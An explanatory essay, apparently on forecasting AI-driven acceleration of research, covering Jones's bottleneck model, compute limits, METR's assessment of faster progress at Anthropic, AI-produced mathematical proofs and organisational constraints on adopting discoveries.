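About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, and people kept all their present tasks, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. The next table applies Jones's formula to other cases, assuming machines do half of all research tasks today. Each figure is the initial increase in the speed of research for a given budget.

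| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Machines no better than today | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | No limit |

The gain is limited to a factor of 225 because people still do some of the tasks. The tenth of tasks that people keep accounts for one-fifteenth of the original budget. Infinitely productive machines do the rest instantly, which makes research 15 times as fast. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks and hire 15 times as many people for them, which multiplies the speed by 15 again. If those people don't exist, or take ten years to train, the gain stops at 15.

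Jones has reasonable evidence that bottlenecks are common. In 2019 he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated their strength in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and the estimate for the median field was close to the harmonic mean. However, they studied differences between the people on a team, not between people and machines. Jones also points out that a computer can run a regression in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved at anything like that rate.

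Under the model, AI research could speed up more than research in most fields. Jones accepts that very capable AI could greatly multiply progress in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but he expects modest gains where experiments take up much of the work, as in drug development. He also treats AI's abilities as given, so his formula leaves out the feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems. It can be used to estimate how much a given AI system could speed up research, but not how soon a better one would take over the remaining tasks.

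### Will AI researchers run out of computing power?

AI research also involves experiments, which require chips. A company with a million AI researchers could still have only enough chips to test a small fraction of their good ideas.

Suppose research depends equally on thinking and experiments, so that doubling both doubles progress but doubling only one raises it by 41 per cent. If the number of experiments stays fixed, the effective *λ* falls from 1 to 0.5 and an *r* of 2 falls to 1, so each doubling takes as long as the last. If research depends less on thinking than on experiments, each doubling takes longer than the last.

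But the number of experiments may not stay fixed. Software that trains models twice as efficiently also lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, provided they can learn what they need from small models. Small models may not be enough, since the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale. If researchers have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, each experiment may still require a lot of compute, however efficient the software becomes.

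In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their basic model, researchers could do so readily, but the result reversed when Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. The same data therefore support either conclusion, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be.

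Better judgement is another way to save computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. It was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts, so it needed about 43 per cent as much to make the same progress. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

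Eight tasks are a small sample, and good judgement on short projects may not carry over to a company's largest training runs. Still, the result undermines the assumption that experiments will remain as scarce as they are for human researchers. Eli Lifland, another of the AI Futures forecasters, expects companies with abundant AI labour to shift toward research that needs less computing power, which would ease the bottleneck further.

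### Faster progress at Anthropic

Some of the best evidence on acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining data and interviewing staff there. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

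Ideas may well have become harder to find during that year, but research effort grew more than enough to compensate. This doesn't establish that *r* is above 1. If capable AI assistants doubled the speed of research once, progress would be twice as fast for a while, then slow down again if *r* were 0.5. The first year of a lasting acceleration would look the same. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

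Individual employees reported much larger gains than the company as a whole achieved. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of everyone, a 12-fold increase in effective labour would have produced only a twofold increase in progress, which corresponds to a *λ* of 0.28. METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence, so the true *λ* could be much higher. But Jones's bottlenecks would produce a large gap like this.

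The amount of code Anthropic writes is also hard to interpret. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argued in July that this implied its researchers were more than twice as productive. If they had spent half their time on other work that code could not replace, even instant coding would only have doubled their output of useful code. An eightfold rise suggests that they found ways to replace some of that other work with code, unless much of the additional code had little value. Either way, overall progress also depends on computing power.

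METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months. But it says that it is not confident in this assessment and that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check the assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question METR's independence, since it relies on the company's cooperation.

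Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but summarized METR's findings as showing that it "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If the most important contributions are the big insights, people still had to supply them in October 2026.

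The METR report nevertheless changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other evidence. The project's members had already moved their forecasts to earlier dates during the year. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, all the update's forecasters thought that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Lifland had previously expected it around 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

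They still account for research getting harder, but they now think AI labour is growing quickly enough to overcome this. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. His caution seems justified, because the main measurement of the acceleration covers one year at one company, and extrapolating from it turns a small error into a large error in the forecast date.

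### Problems that people had already posed

Faster progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily involve big insights, but AI has also solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

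Several other results led up to this one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis in August. The hypothesis holds that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line. Claude did not prove it then, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from about 42 per cent to more than 66 per cent. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI then released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Each took an average of about three hours of computation, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189*.

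The results in cryptography are less famous but matter more in practice. Lattice cryptography protects data with problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, which cryptographers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers reporting results from an internal Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems of this kind far faster than cryptographers had thought possible, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) finds that this quantum attack does not break the current US standards, but predicts that the attack will improve.

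These achievements are good evidence that AI can relieve the burden of knowledge. The employee who asked about the Riemann hypothesis obtained a result at the frontier of number theory without learning any number theory. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2026) compared research to opening doors along an endless hallway. People search near the doors they know, and those who stray further tend to produce less influential work, a gap that has widened since the 1970s. AI is trained on writing about the whole hallway, so it can easily combine ideas from distant fields.

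Jones added that a promising direction is usually the beginning of a research project. DeepMind's GNoME system suggested about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew of, but someone still has to make a material and find a use for it. In mathematics, a checked proof completes much more of the work, which helps explain why AI's greatest successes have come there.

All the famous problems were also ones that people had posed in advance. Mathematicians knew exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to establish, and cryptographers had long asked whether quantum computers could break lattice systems. TasteVal's goals are also set in advance. AI is good at "the type of research taste we can measure", as Mowshowitz put it in *AI #189*. Natural selection and quantum mechanics, by contrast, changed which questions scientists asked.

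Solving old problems isn't fully separate from posing new questions, because a solution can require a new concept that later matters more than the solution itself. The recent proofs may contain such concepts, but their importance would take time to recognize, so it is too early to know. For the same reason, the lack of a celebrated new question from AI in 2026 is weak evidence that AI can't produce one.

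Gusev and Bernal Neira came closer to testing this. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, though they estimated that a full review would take months. Most of the work looked like the incremental advances of ordinary science. So AI systems can find their own research questions, but this experiment gives no sign yet that they find revolutionary ones.

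Demis Hassabis has proposed a harder test, which Kanchwala described in October 2026. Developers would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The system would have to combine physics with a kind of geometry that few physicists knew. Einstein needed help with it from a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann. A success would therefore be strong evidence that AI can ease the burden of knowledge.

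Whether a success would also show that AI can ask new questions depends on the instructions. By 1911, Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and had predicted that gravity bends light. Telling the system to find a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity would supply much of the question. A failure would also be ambiguous. It could reflect a lack of training data, since the surviving text from before 1911 amounts to a small fraction of what developers use to train modern systems.

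Whether AI can pose new questions may not matter much for AI timelines. Researchers have already identified the abilities that Hassabis thinks are missing, such as continual learning and long-term planning. If AI solves known problems in AI research as well as it does in mathematics, it could supply the insights needed for these abilities without inventing a new field. But researchers would need good ways to test the solutions, and it is harder to check whether a system plans well over several years than whether a proof is correct.

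### People and organisations as the limit

Even if AI makes discoveries very quickly, people may take much longer to act on them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving rapidly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on changes in how people and organisations work than on capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

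The delay they describe already occurs in research. Gusev and Bernal Neira found that checking results had replaced producing them as the slowest step. They cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 per cent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Universities and journals rely on authors to check their own work before anyone else reviews it, and an author whose agents write a hundred papers can't do that. AI reviewers and machine-checked proofs will help, but laboratories will still have to decide which discoveries to pursue.

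This argument is more about what happens after human-level AI than about when it arrives. A hospital may need years to change its procedures around a new AI system, while an AI company can start using its own model the day it finishes training. Kapoor and his co-authors could therefore be right about organisations even if human-level AI arrives soon. Their point about open-ended tasks challenges short timelines more directly. METR measured the doubling at Anthropic on well-defined tasks, and if progress on open-ended ones has not accelerated as much, forecasts based on that doubling will give dates that are too early.
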